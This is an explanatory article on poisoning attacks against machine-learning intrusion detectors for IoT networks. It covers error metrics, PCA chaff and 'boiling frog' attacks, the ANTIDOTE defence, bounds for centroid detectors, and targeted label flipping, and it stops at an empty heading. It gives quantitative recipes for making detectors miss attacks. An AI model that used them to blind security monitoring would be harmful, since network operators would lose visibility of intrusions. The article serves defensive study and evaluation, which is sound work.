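# How poisoning attacks make IoT intrusion detectors miss malicious traffic

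## How a learned IoT intrusion detector works and how its errors are counted

An intrusion detector watches network traffic or sensor data and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of networked devices such as cameras, thermostats, meters and industrial sensors. Researchers have built many IoT detectors that learn from past traffic what attacks or ordinary traffic look like. In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts the data the model learns from so that the trained detector makes errors that help the attacker, typically by classifying malicious traffic as benign. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for computer worms, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

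A poisoned detector keeps running. It still raises alarms, and some of the figures by which people judge it may hardly move.

### From a camera's packets to an alarm

*Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) tested a detector on a working network of eight security cameras that streamed video to a recorder at another site. Each camera sent a few hundred packets a second. The packets pass through a gateway, the router that joins the local devices to the wider network. Capture software copies them there, and a parser reads each one's arrival time, size and addresses.

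Most designs then group the packets into flows. A flow summarizes one network connection, including its duration, packet count and byte count. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) lists the usual features: protocol, ports, flags, byte and packet counts, the gaps between packets, the rate of new connections and the variety of destinations. None of these requires the detector to read the packets' contents, which helps with privacy.

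The dataset in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) has 98 attributes per flow. Removing 17 administrative fields and annotations leaves 81, of which 55 describe behaviour: traffic volumes, duration, packet sizes, timing, and the control flags that open and close connections. The other 26 are addresses, ports, protocol details and clock times, and these can mislead a model. For example, if most attacks in the training data come from one part of the network, the model may learn to recognise that address range and learn nothing about attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem.

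For each packet, Kitsune computes 115 statistics about the sender and the conversation: 23 measures of size, rate and timing, each over five time windows, ranging from the last 100 milliseconds to the last minute. These statistics provide context because a single request to open a connection may be routine or one of millions in a flood, and the packet alone does not show which.

Either way, the model receives a row of numbers and returns a score, and the detector raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) describes an industrial set-up in which a sensor publishes its readings to a server through MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. The router saves the traffic to a file, and a detector in the security operations centre analyses the file. Analysts investigate the alerts by hand,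 but they receive none for traffic that the detector classifies as benign.

### Why the detector learns, and from what

The older alternative is a list of signatures, which are patterns that experts have written down from known attacks. Mirsky and colleagues used one such system, Suricata, as a baseline, with 13,465 rules. They note that signature systems raise far fewer false alarms than anomaly detectors but cannot recognise threats that nobody has written a rule for.

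That gap is a bigger problem in IoT networks. *Intelligent defense at the edge* (Kumar and Jerlin, 2026), a survey of 114 studies, describes many kinds of devices, often with old firmware, poor authentication and insecure protocols, and often at scattered sites where nobody can check them in person. Many have too little memory and processing power to run conventional security software. If the owner cannot patch or guard every device, the practical alternative is to monitor their traffic from the gateway. The gateway's resources are limited too, so Mirsky and colleagues tested their detector on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, where it handled about 5,400 packets a second on one processor core.

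Learned detectors come in two main families. One is the classifier, which trains on examples labelled benign or attack. *FIRCE* (2026), for instance, trains a neural network on labelled traffic from a laboratory network of one router and ten commercial devices, after converting the traffic into standardised flow features. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface that separates the inputs it classifies as benign from those it classifies as attacks. With only two features, such as packets per second and average packet size, the boundary would be a line or curve on a graph. With 55 features, it is a surface in 55 dimensions. Training places this surface so that it separates the two labelled groups with few errors. Changing some of the labels, or adding examples in the right places, therefore changes the best position for the surface.

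An anomaly detector trains on traffic presumed normal and raises an alarm at large deviations. Its boundary encloses the normal region, and everything outside counts as suspect. Kitsune draws this boundary with autoencoders, neural networks that squeeze their input through a narrow middle layer and then try to rebuild it. After practice on normal traffic they rebuild normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. The score is the rebuilding error, the root mean squared difference between the n input numbers x and their reconstructions x′:

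s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / n )

The simplest threshold is φβ, where φ is the largest score during training and β is a sensitivity factor of at least 1 that the user picks. The boundary is the set of inputs whose score equals φβ. Because φ is a maximum, a single strange packet during training can raise it permanently. Mirsky and colleagues mention a gentler threshold based on how improbable a score is under the distribution of training scores.

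Both families depend on something that is hard to guarantee. Classifiers need correct labels, and Arp and colleagues point out that reliable ones are typically unavailable for network attacks, so researchers fall back on heuristics and outside sources. Labelling is also expensive, and a classifier knows only the kinds of attack in its training set. Anomaly detectors escape the labelling but need a clean training period. Kitsune's ran from about 8 to 52 minutes in the various experiments, and during that time the system takes all traffic to be benign. Its designers say openly that an intruder who is already present may go undetected afterwards. (Some systems mix the approaches, with a few labels or mostly benign data.)

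### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Compare a detector's verdicts with the truth and every flow lands in one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. A true positive (TP) is an attack that raises an alarm. A false negative (FN) is an attack that the detector calls benign, in other words a miss. A false positive (FP) is a benign flow that raises an alarm, and a true negative (TN) is a benign flow that passes quietly. The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

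- False negative rate, the share of attacks that the detector calls benign: FN / (TP + FN)
- Recall, also called the true positive rate or detection rate: TP / (TP + FN), which equals one minus the false negative rate
- False positive rate, the share of benign traffic that the detector calls an attack: FP / (FP + TN)
- Precision, the share of alarms that are real: TP / (TP + FP)
- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
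- F1, which combines precision and recall (their harmonic mean): 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Some detectors also name the type of attack. A detector that labels a flood as a scan still raises an alarm, so the error does not count as a miss. A study that reports only accuracy over a dozen attack types can therefore show a large drop even when the detector misses no more attacks than before.

The threshold sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Lowering it makes the detector flag more attacks but also more benign flows, and raising it has the opposite effect. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, but it also flags all benign traffic. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) compares this to calling everything with a large red nose a clown, which finds all the clowns but also Rudolph the reindeer. The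 ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and whoever deploys the detector picks a point on it. Ahsan and Liu call this the operation point.

Comparisons between detectors involve the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, recovered the counts behind published results. In one comparison, a quantum version of a standard classifier had a false positive rate of 3.329% and recall of 93.682%, against 6.875% and 93.955% for a conventional method. On that test set of 9,251 benign and 11,332 attack cases, the quantum version raised 328 fewer false alarms and missed 31 more attacks. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

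For this reason, careful evaluations hold one error rate fixed and report the other. Mirsky and colleagues set Kitsune's threshold so that 0.1% of benign packets would raise alarms, then counted the misses. Arp and colleagues later compared Kitsune at that setting with a simple rule that looked only at how many packets arrived every ten seconds. They tested both on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over IoT devices, as it infected a camera. Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets, and the simple rule caught 99.6%. They do not conclude that counting packets is enough on real networks. The recorded infection produced a lot of traffic, while real infections would probably make up a tiny share of it, so high recall in a laboratory can simply mean that the attacks were easy to detect.

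Changing a detector's threshold moves it along a fixed curve of misses against false alarms, so extra misses come with fewer false alarms. Poisoning can change the curve itself, or shift the decision boundary in one place, so misses can rise while the false positive rate stays the same.

### A million flows

Suppose a gateway handles 1,000,000 flows, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, which produces about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose also that poisoning raises the number of attacks the detector misses from 20 to 400 without changing the number of false alarms.

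| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected (TP) | 980 | 600 |
| Attacks missed (FN) | 20 | 400 |
| False alarms (FP) | 999 | 999 |
| Benign flows passed (TN) | 998,001 | 998,001 |
| False negative rate | 2% | 40% |
| Recall | 98% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| F1 | 0.658 | 0.462 |
| Accuracy | 99.898% | 99.860% |

The detector now misses twenty times as many attacks, but its accuracy has fallen by only 0.038 percentage points. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.9%, higher than the accuracy in either column.

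The arithmetic is simple. If p is the share of attacks in the traffic, then

accuracy = 1 − p × (false negative rate) − (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

so a rise of 38 points in the false negative rate costs p × 38 points of accuracy. With p at one in a thousand, that is 0.038. On the test set of 9,251 benign and 11,332 attack cases, where p is about 0.55, the same damage would cost nearly 21 points. Accuracy losses from different poisoning experiments are therefore not comparable unless the mix of traffic is similar, and many test sets contain far more attacks than a real network would.

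The effect also appears in measured results without an attacker. Arp and colleagues trained a detector of malicious Android apps on two datasets that differed only in where the malware came from. Recall was 96.4% on one and 84.6% on the other, while accuracy was 99.4% and 98.0%, a difference most readers would overlook.

Precision and F1 both change in the million-flow example, but neither isolates the problem. F1 falls whether misses or false alarms increase. Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. In the classic paper on this effect, Axelsson considered a site with a million log records a day, 20 of which belonged to intrusions. Even with perfect detection, only about two thirds of alarms are real at a false positive rate of one in 100,000, and about 2% at one in a thousand. At the lower of these rates, cutting detection from 100% to 70% reduces the share of real alarms only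 to 58%, so someone who judged the detector by that share would barely notice that it had begun to miss three intrusions in ten.

The example's false alarm rate of 0.1% is probably optimistic. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) puts the rate at around 1% for most learned detectors, with rare exceptions at 0.1%. At 1%, the million flows would produce 9,990 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in eleven would be real, even before any poisoning.

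The figure to look for in a poisoning experiment is the false negative rate, read alongside the false positive rate and preferably separately for each type of attack. Computing the false negative rate requires knowing which flows were attacks. Experimenters know this because they staged the attacks, but the staff of a live network mostly have only the detector's output.

### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's options

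Poisoning happens during training, while evasion happens at detection time and leaves the model unchanged. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters malicious traffic, for example its timing or packet sizes, until the model classifies it as benign. The training data are still sound after evasion, but retraining a poisoned model on the same data reproduces the fault.

Manipulating traffic at detection time can also cause false alarms. Ahsan and Liu altered harmless MQTT messages so that detectors classified them as attacks, with success rates between 80.19% and 100%. They estimated that the extra alarms raised the delay in investigating genuine alerts from 9.49 to 11.41 hours over a day. This was not poisoning, because the model was unchanged, but a poisoner can also aim for false alarms.

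An attacker can influence what a detector learns in four ways. One is label flipping, in which an attacker with access to the labels marks recorded attacks as benign without changing their features. An attacker without that access can still send traffic into the network while training data is being collected. Someone else then labels that traffic, or it is assumed to be normal. Adding data without being able to change its labels is called clean-label poisoning. NIST considers it a realistic threat because labelling often takes place outside the training system.

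In industrial plants, detectors may be trained on sensor readings. Operators often retrain them on fresh data because the plant's signals drift over time. NIST describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining so that the real attack later passes as normal. The last way in is through federated learning, where many sites send model updates, not traffic records, to a server that combines them. A compromised site can send a harmful update without tampering with any training data.

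Attackers use these routes for three aims. The first is general damage, which NIST calls an availability attack. It makes the detector worse overall, through misses, false alarms or both, until it is of little use. NIST says ordinary performance metrics usually expose such attacks because the degradation is large. That is reasonable when the test set has trustworthy labels and many attacks, but less so when the metric is accuracy on traffic like the million flows above.

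A more selective attacker wants the detector to miss one kind of attack but otherwise work as before. If 30 of the 1,000 attacks in the example were of that kind and the detector missed all of them in addition to its usual 20, the overall false negative rate would rise only from 2% to 5%.

A backdoor is a still narrower attack, in which the detector learns to label traffic benign when it contains a pattern chosen by the attacker but behaves normally on other inputs. The attacker must plant the pattern in the training data and later add it to the attack traffic. Ordinary test traffic does not contain the pattern, so both error rates can look good. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks containing the pattern that the detector labels benign.

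## 2006 to 2012: attacks on detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like

Polygraph was one of the worm-signature programs that researchers attacked in 2006. It built signatures from byte sequences that many flows in a pool of suspicious traffic shared. Unrelated flows always get into such a pool, and Polygraph's designers reported that it still worked when these flows made up 80% of the pool. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, simulated a worm that sends a harmless decoy along with each copy of itself. The decoys looked suspicious enough to enter the pool but lacked the bytes that the real attack depends on. One decoy per copy, or 50% of the pool, could stop Polygraph from reliably producing useful signatures, even though it had tolerated a larger share of accidental noise.

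An anomaly detector is easier to poison than the classifiers targeted in later attacks. It learns from unlabeled traffic, so an attacker only has to send traffic during training and doesn't have to corrupt labels.

### The normal subspace and the residual

Much of the work from these years concerns a single detector for backbone networks, the large networks that carry traffic between cities and providers. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot designed it in *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004) to detect sudden changes in traffic volume, such as those caused by denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with more traffic than it can handle. The detector's only input is the volume on every link in each ten-minute interval. This data is easy to collect but hard to interpret, because a surge between two cities crosses several links, and the other traffic on each link can be much larger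 than the surge.

The detector therefore analyzes all the links at once. Their volumes tend to rise and fall together, so 40-odd link volumes vary in far fewer than 40 independent ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these by identifying the direction in the data along which the volumes vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Lakhina and colleagues applied PCA to Abilene, which connected US universities, and to Sprint's European network, and found that three or four directions captured the vast majority of the variance.

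Those few directions span what they call the normal subspace. Let y be the vector of link volumes at one moment, with the averages subtracted, and let the columns of P be the chosen directions, each of length one. Then

normal part = P Pᵀ y

residual = y − P Pᵀ y

and the detector raises an alarm if the residual is too large. The decision boundary is a kind of tube around the subspace. Across the tube, only small deviations pass. Along it, the detector accepts changes of any size, because big swings in those directions are what it has learned to treat as normal. An attacker who can turn the tube until it points along a planned flood can hide the flood inside it.

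### Turning the subspace with chaff

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, turned the PCA subspace by adding chaff, meaningless extra traffic with high variance. PCA's directions depend only on variance, so chaff whose volume varies widely on the route between two sites pulls the subspace towards that route.

As a two-dimensional example, suppose normal traffic has a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 at right angles to it, and the detector keeps one component, which lies along the first direction. The attacker plans a flood that points 60 degrees away from that component. A flood of size 100 leaves a residual of 100 × sin 60°, or about 87, so a detector with a threshold of 60 catches it. If the attacker adds chaff with a variance of 100 along the flood's direction during training, the variances along the two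 directions are roughly equal, and the component settles about halfway between them, 30 degrees from each. The same flood then leaves a residual of about 50, and the detector misses it.

The experiments used data from Abilene's 12 sites. Each week of data consisted of 2,016 five-minute measurements of 54 links, including those where traffic enters and leaves the network. The detector kept four components. An attacker sent chaff from one compromised site for a week, the detector trained on that week's traffic, and the denial-of-service attack came the following week. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of such attacks. Chaff that raised the average volume on the affected links by 4% doubled that rate, and a 10% rise brought it to 24%.

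These percentages measure the rise in traffic volume, so a 10% rise is not comparable with control of 10% of the training examples in another study. Each five-minute measurement combines everyone's traffic, so the attacker cannot add training examples. They can only alter existing ones, a little at a time and in as many intervals as they like. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) treats this as a separate model of the attacker's power, measured by the size of the alteration.

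Huang and colleagues also limited their attacker to chaff that fit within the links' capacity. The attacker could not delay or discard other people's traffic or falsify the volume reports that the detector received.

How much the attacker knew also mattered. The 24% came from adding more chaff when the volume entering the compromised site was already above average. Switching at random between no chaff and a fixed amount did less damage. Huang and colleagues give a slightly higher figure, 28% at a 10% rise in volume, for a locally informed attacker, who sees only the traffic at the compromised site. Their baseline was 3.67%. They also modelled an attacker who knew the present and future traffic on every link, which is impossible in practice but helps to show the limits of the method.

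Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more principal components does not help as a defense. This makes sense geometrically, since a larger normal subspace can contain more of the chaff.

Some of this fragility was specific to PCA. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2007), Ringberg, Soule and colleagues studied a week of traffic from the Abilene and Geant backbones and found the detector difficult to tune in practice even without an attacker. The miss rates above were measured for this detector on one network, and a more robust detector might have missed fewer attacks. The underlying weakness is more general, because any model that treats frequent large swings in traffic as normal gives an attacker a reason to produce them.

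### Boiling frogs

To keep up with changing traffic, the detector in the Berkeley group's experiments retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, after discarding everything it had flagged as anomalous. Each new model's training data therefore depended on what the previous model had flagged.

The group's "boiling frog" attacks, named after the folk tale of a frog that stays in a pot if the water heats slowly enough, exploit this. The attacker starts with so little chaff that the current model flags hardly any of it. Retraining on the rest tilts the subspace slightly, so the model accepts a bit more chaff the following week. In the last week, the attacker stops the chaff and launches the flood. Rubinstein and colleagues reported a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks in which the volume grew by 5% a week.

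Huang and colleagues compared four schedules, in which the amount of chaff grew by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. At 5% and 15%, the false negative rate rose significantly within a few weeks. The slower schedules took many weeks to do the same damage but were harder to notice. The group's *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* (2009) describes this as a good trade for the attacker, who waits moderately longer but needs far less chaff.

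That paper also plotted ROC curves for detectors trained on contaminated data and found that even small attacks could undermine these detectors. Resetting the threshold would therefore not have restored the original balance between misses and false alarms.

### ANTIDOTE

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) evaluated three poisoning schemes and developed a replacement for the detector. The replacement, ANTIDOTE, still uses a normal subspace but finds it differently. The original detector was vulnerable because it relied on variance, which squares every deviation and so gives extreme values disproportionate weight.

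ANTIDOTE uses an existing algorithm called PCA-Grid, which looks for directions that maximize the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the readings from their own median, and it is less sensitive to extreme readings than the variance is. For example, the readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a variance of 2 and a median absolute deviation of 1. Changing the 12 to 110 raises the variance to about 1,617 but leaves the median absolute deviation at 1. ANTIDOTE then sets its alarm threshold with a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values than the bell curve does.

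A few intervals of extreme chaff therefore have much less influence on the subspace. Huang and colleagues write that the method substantially reduces the effect of outliers and can reject poisonous training data. In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) call the robust detector resilient to poisoning and add that it keeps a significantly lower false positive rate when poisoned. So the method recovered some of the detector's precision as well as its ability to catch floods.

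ANTIDOTE relies on robust statistics, which limit the harm from a small fraction of bad data only if the rest is sound. That assumption may not hold when an attacker adds a little chaff to most of the intervals in a week. ANTIDOTE did well against the attacks its designers tried, but those tests don't show how it would perform against a cleverer one.

### A detector with a moving centre

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) thought purely experimental work could not avoid this gap, because experiments show only what happened, while security concerns the worst case. They wanted a mathematical limit on the attacker's gain, so they chose a very simple detector.

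The detector stores n training points and computes their mean, the centre c. If a new point x is farther than a fixed radius r from c, the detector raises an alarm and discards x. Otherwise, it adds x to the stored data and recomputes c. The attacker wants the detector to accept an attack point A that is initially farther than r from c, and can only send new points. The analysis also assumes that the attacker knows the detector and its current state throughout, because a system offers little security if it depends on keeping its workings secret.

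A poison point has an effect only if the detector accepts it, so it must lie within r of the current centre. The best choice is a point at distance r from the centre, in the direction of A. Each such point moves the centre and the ball slightly closer to A.

How far it drags the centre depends on what happens to old data. Suppose first that the detector keeps everything. The k-th poison point is then one of n + k, so it moves the mean by r/(n + k). After m poison points the total shift is

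r × [1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+m)] ≈ r ln((n+m)/n)

The attacker needs about n(e^(s/r) − 1) points to shift the centre by s. With n = 1,000, a shift of 2r takes 1,000 × (e² − 1), or about 6,400 points. The number grows exponentially with the distance, a reassuring result that Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had already reached in 2006.

A detector can instead hold only n points and drop one whenever it accepts another. In the simplest version, it updates the centre as if the dropped point lay exactly there. Each poison point then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it, so m points move it by rm/n. For the same shift of 2r, the attacker needs 2n points, or 2,000 when n is 1,000.

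| Desired shift | Points needed if the detector keeps all data | Points needed if it keeps the latest total at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 |
| 5r | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Discarding old data helps an attacker who poisons a detector slowly. A detector that keeps all its data gives each new point less weight than the one before and never removes the original clean data. If the store has a fixed size, new points always carry the same weight and gradually replace the clean data.

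Kloft and Laskov checked other ways of choosing which point to drop. Removing a random point gives the attacker the same linear progress on average, and removing the oldest is no safer. In simulations, the attack also advanced linearly against a rule that removes the stored point nearest to the new one, which they had some hope for because it keeps the stored data varied. With many features, the attack advanced faster against this rule than against the simplest one.

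Keeping every point does little to help, because the detector then adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change, which is the reason it retrains. A larger store is a compromise. With 10,000 stored points, the attacker needs 20,000 points to achieve a shift of 2r, but the detector also needs ten times as much new traffic to catch up with a real change in the network. Anyone who retrains a neural detector on fresh data from an industrial plant faces the same trade-off.

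Kloft and Laskov tested their analysis on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute, together with 20 real exploits against web servers. The exploits lay between 0.058r and 0.179r outside the ball. At these distances the logarithm is almost a straight line, so a detector that never discarded old data would have made the attacker send only about a tenth more traffic (top row of the table). Keeping old data is a strong defence against attacks that look very unlike normal traffic, but a detector is probably least likely to miss those anyway.

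One experiment tested the attack on a detector that stored 250 requests and used the rule that drops the nearest neighbour. The attack needed roughly 5 to 88 poison requests, or 2% to 35% of the number stored, depending on the exploit. It progressed at about half the theoretical speed because real requests could only approximate the ideal poison points.

### When genuine traffic pulls back

All these counts assume that every new point comes from the attacker, but on a live network genuine traffic also arrives and pulls the centre back.

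Let ν be the share of new points that the attacker supplies, which is the poisoning rate in this model, and let the centre already have moved a distance d towards A. The next point is poison with probability ν and then moves the centre forward by r/n. Otherwise it is genuine, comes on average from the original centre, and moves the current one back by d/n. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)d, which gives

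d = r × ν/(1 − ν)

The expected shift never exceeds this limit, however long the attack continues. If the attacker sends 5% of the traffic, the limit is about 0.053r. At 20% it is 0.25r, and at 50% it is r. To reach an expected shift of 2r, the attacker must send more than two thirds of the traffic.

This guarantee is much stronger than the exponential one, and it applies to a detector that discards old data. Prolonging the attack helps the attacker only up to a limit, which depends on the attacker's share of the traffic.

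For the 20 web exploits, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need to produce at least 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Simulations closely matched these minimums. The attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14% for the hardest exploit, and succeeded with 6% and failed with 4.5% for the easiest. On a busy website, producing even 5% of all requests could take considerable resources.

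The limit assumes that the detector accepts all genuine points. Once the ball has moved far enough, some of them fall outside it. They raise false alarms, and because the detector discards them they no longer pull the centre back, so the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov turned this into a defence: stop updating when the false positive rate passes a set level α, and go back to a safe earlier state. The limit on the expected shift then becomes

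r × (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic, with α at 0.5%, that is 0.058r, hardly more than the simpler model's 0.053r. They found that 0.5% worked on their web data. A much lower α would switch off retraining almost permanently, and a high one would let the attack through. They suggest holding back new training data, perhaps for a day, until there is enough to estimate the false positive rate with confidence.

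In practice, analysts have to spend time establishing that the alarms are false. The proof also assumes a fixed radius and genuine traffic that stays centred where it began, although drift is the usual reason for updating a detector. Kloft and Laskov fixed the radius deliberately, because attackers could poison a learned radius too. Kitsune learns its threshold during training, so the guarantee would not cover it.

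Because the attack depends on the attacker's share of traffic, small IoT networks may be easier to poison than large sites. Few attackers can supply a tenth of the traffic on a backbone or a popular website, and the attempt would be conspicuous. On a network of eight similar cameras, one hijacked camera supplies about 12.5% without sending any more than its neighbours do. In Kloft and Laskov's model, that share allows a shift of up to 0.14r. Whether 0.14r is enough depends on how far the intended attack lies from normal traffic, and the distances for web exploits do not carry over to cameras.

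## 2011 to 2018: how false labels and crafted samples move a classifier's boundary

From about 2011, researchers began to study how much damage false labels could do to classifiers.

### Flipping labels at random

Let η(x) be the true probability that a flow with features x is an attack. If 80 of every 100 flows with these features are attacks, η(x) is 0.8. A classifier with enough data and flexibility learns this probability from the labels, and makes the fewest errors by raising an alarm whenever the probability exceeds 0.5.

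Now suppose an attacker changes a randomly chosen share q of the attack labels to benign. On average, only 80(1 − q) of those 80 attacks keep the right label. The classifier therefore learns (1 − q)η(x) instead of η(x), and it raises an alarm only if

(1 − q) η(x) > 0.5, or equivalently η(x) > 1 / (2(1 − q))

The true probability needed for an alarm rises from 0.5 to 0.625 at q = 0.2, to 0.714 at q = 0.3 and to 1 at q = 0.5, where the alarms stop. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) calls this rule the corrupted Bayes classifier. It predicts the corrupted labels as well as any classifier can, so the training itself has worked correctly.

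As an invented example, take 1,000 attacks and 10,000 benign flows that fall into five groups of similar flows.

| True probability of attack | Attacks | Benign flows | Share of attack labels to flip before the alarms stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 792 | 8 | 49.5% |
| 0.80 | 120 | 30 | 37.5% |
| 0.65 | 52 | 28 | 23.1% |
| 0.55 | 22 | 18 | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 14 | 9,916 | none, already missed |

As the attacker flips more attack labels, the detector first misses the attacks nearest its boundary and misses the clearest ones last. It misses 14 attacks with clean labels, 36 when 20% of the attack labels are flipped, 88 at 30%, 208 at 40% and all 1,000 at 50%. False alarms fall from 84 to zero over the same range. The first 200 flips add only 22 missed attacks, while the last 100 add 792. Flipping half of the attack labels changes 500 labels, only 4.5% of the training data, so a poisoning rate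 is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of.

Flipping a share r of benign labels to "attack" has the opposite effect, because the detector then raises an alarm once η(x) exceeds (0.5 − r)/(1 − r), which is 0.375 at r = 0.2. Benign flows that look somewhat suspicious set off alarms, and the detector misses fewer attacks. Changing the same share of labels usually takes more flips in this direction, because benign flows outnumber attacks. In the example, r = 0.2 means 2,000 flipped labels, compared with 200 for q = 0.2.

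Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, give a formula that covers both directions at once:

η(x) > (0.5 − r) / (1 − q − r)

If q and r are equal and below one half, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the boundary does not move. Accidental labelling mistakes that affect both classes equally therefore do much less harm than an attacker who flips labels in one direction.

Since the learned probability is (1 − q)η(x), a defender can recover the original boundary by lowering the alarm threshold from 0.5 to (1 − q)/2, which is 0.35 at q = 0.3. So random one-way flipping only moves the detector along its existing curve of misses against false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues derive the equivalent correction for training and report accuracy above 88% on synthetic data with 40% of the labels corrupted. But the defender has to know or estimate q, and the correction works only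 if the flips are random.

### A hundred labels in the right place

An attacker usually has no reason to flip labels at random. Suppose a training set has 10,000 attack examples, and 200 of them come from one type of device, such as a particular camera. If the attacker scatters 101 flips over all the attacks, q is about 1%, and the probability needed for an alarm rises from 0.5 to 0.505, which changes hardly anything. If all 101 flips fall on the camera's examples, only 99 of those keep the right label. The learned probability of attack for such flows is then at most 0.495, so the detector lets them all through.

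The attacker has hidden the whole group by changing about 1% of the attack labels, and the overall false negative rate rises by only two percentage points. If some benign flows resemble the camera's attacks, the attacker needs even fewer flips. With a true attack probability of 0.8, for example, 76 are enough. Lowering the threshold for the whole detector is a poor fix because it would add false alarms across all traffic to correct an error in one group.

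*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) states that a classifier's tolerance for false labels depends on where they lie in the feature space. Classifiers can withstand evenly spread false labels up to a tipping point, which is half of all labels when there are two classes.

This calculation assumes that the model can distinguish the camera's flows from the rest and classifies them using only examples of the same kind. Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, prove that such a model is vulnerable to label flipping in any subgroup, because it has to choose each subgroup's most common label. Real models fit this assumption less well. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the idea with an attacker who could add mislabelled examples but not change existing ones, and who had similar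 data but not the training set. They trained a small neural network to predict from census records whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, and attacked groups defined by education, race and gender.

When the attacker added as many false examples as a group had members, the error rate rose by 46.7 percentage points in the worst-hit group, but by an average of only 14.8 points across the ten worst-hit groups. The attack did better on some images. Adding 126 points, about 0.5% of a training set of 25,000 pictures, raised the error on one subgroup to 74%, while accuracy elsewhere stayed similar.

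Predicting which groups are at risk is hard. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found that vulnerability varied widely between groups in the census data, even under much stronger attacks than random flipping. Gupta and colleagues report that group size did not predict vulnerability in that work, which used linear models. In their own 1,626 experiments on images and text, larger models were more vulnerable.

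### Where the formula breaks down

The formula describes an ideal learner that recovers the probability at every point separately. A linear model can't do this because its boundary is a single flat surface, so false labels for one camera can't shift the boundary for that camera's traffic alone. The many correctly labelled attacks from other devices may hold the boundary in place, and the detector then still catches the camera's attacks. If the boundary moves, the detector also misclassifies unrelated traffic, which makes the poisoning easier to notice.

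A very flexible model departs from the formula in the opposite direction, because it can memorise individual false labels. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep networks can memorise poisoned samples without getting much worse on benign ones. The extreme case is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new flow the label of the most similar training example. If an attack is so clear that η(x) is practically 1, the formula predicts that randomly flipping 20% of labels will not hide it, but the nearest-neighbour model misses it 20% of the time, whenever the closest example has a flipped label.

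Increasing the number of voting neighbours brings the model closer to the formula again. The figures below are the probability that most of the voting neighbours have false labels, assuming they are all attacks and the attacker flips attack labels at random.

| Neighbours that vote | Attacks missed at 20% flipping | Attacks missed at 40% flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 31.7% |
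| 25 | 0.04% | 15.4% |

Random forests average in a similar way. Each decision tree trains on a different random sample of the data, so a scattered false label misleads only some of them, and combining all the trees' votes dampens its effect. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, lists several studies that propose this technique, known as bagging, as a defence for other kinds of model.

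Voting among models can guarantee that a limited number of false examples won't change a detector's decision. If a defender splits the training data into 100 separate parts and trains one model on each, a single false example can mislead only one model. If the models vote 80 to 20 that a flow is an attack, an attacker must corrupt at least 30 examples to change the result. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines this approach. The drawback is that each model learns from much less data.

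This averaging does little against the attack on the camera. Most of the attack's examples carry the same false label, so most neighbours and most trees give the same wrong answer. Experiments on IoT traffic, which began in 2018, show how closely real detectors follow these patterns.

### Choosing the most harmful labels

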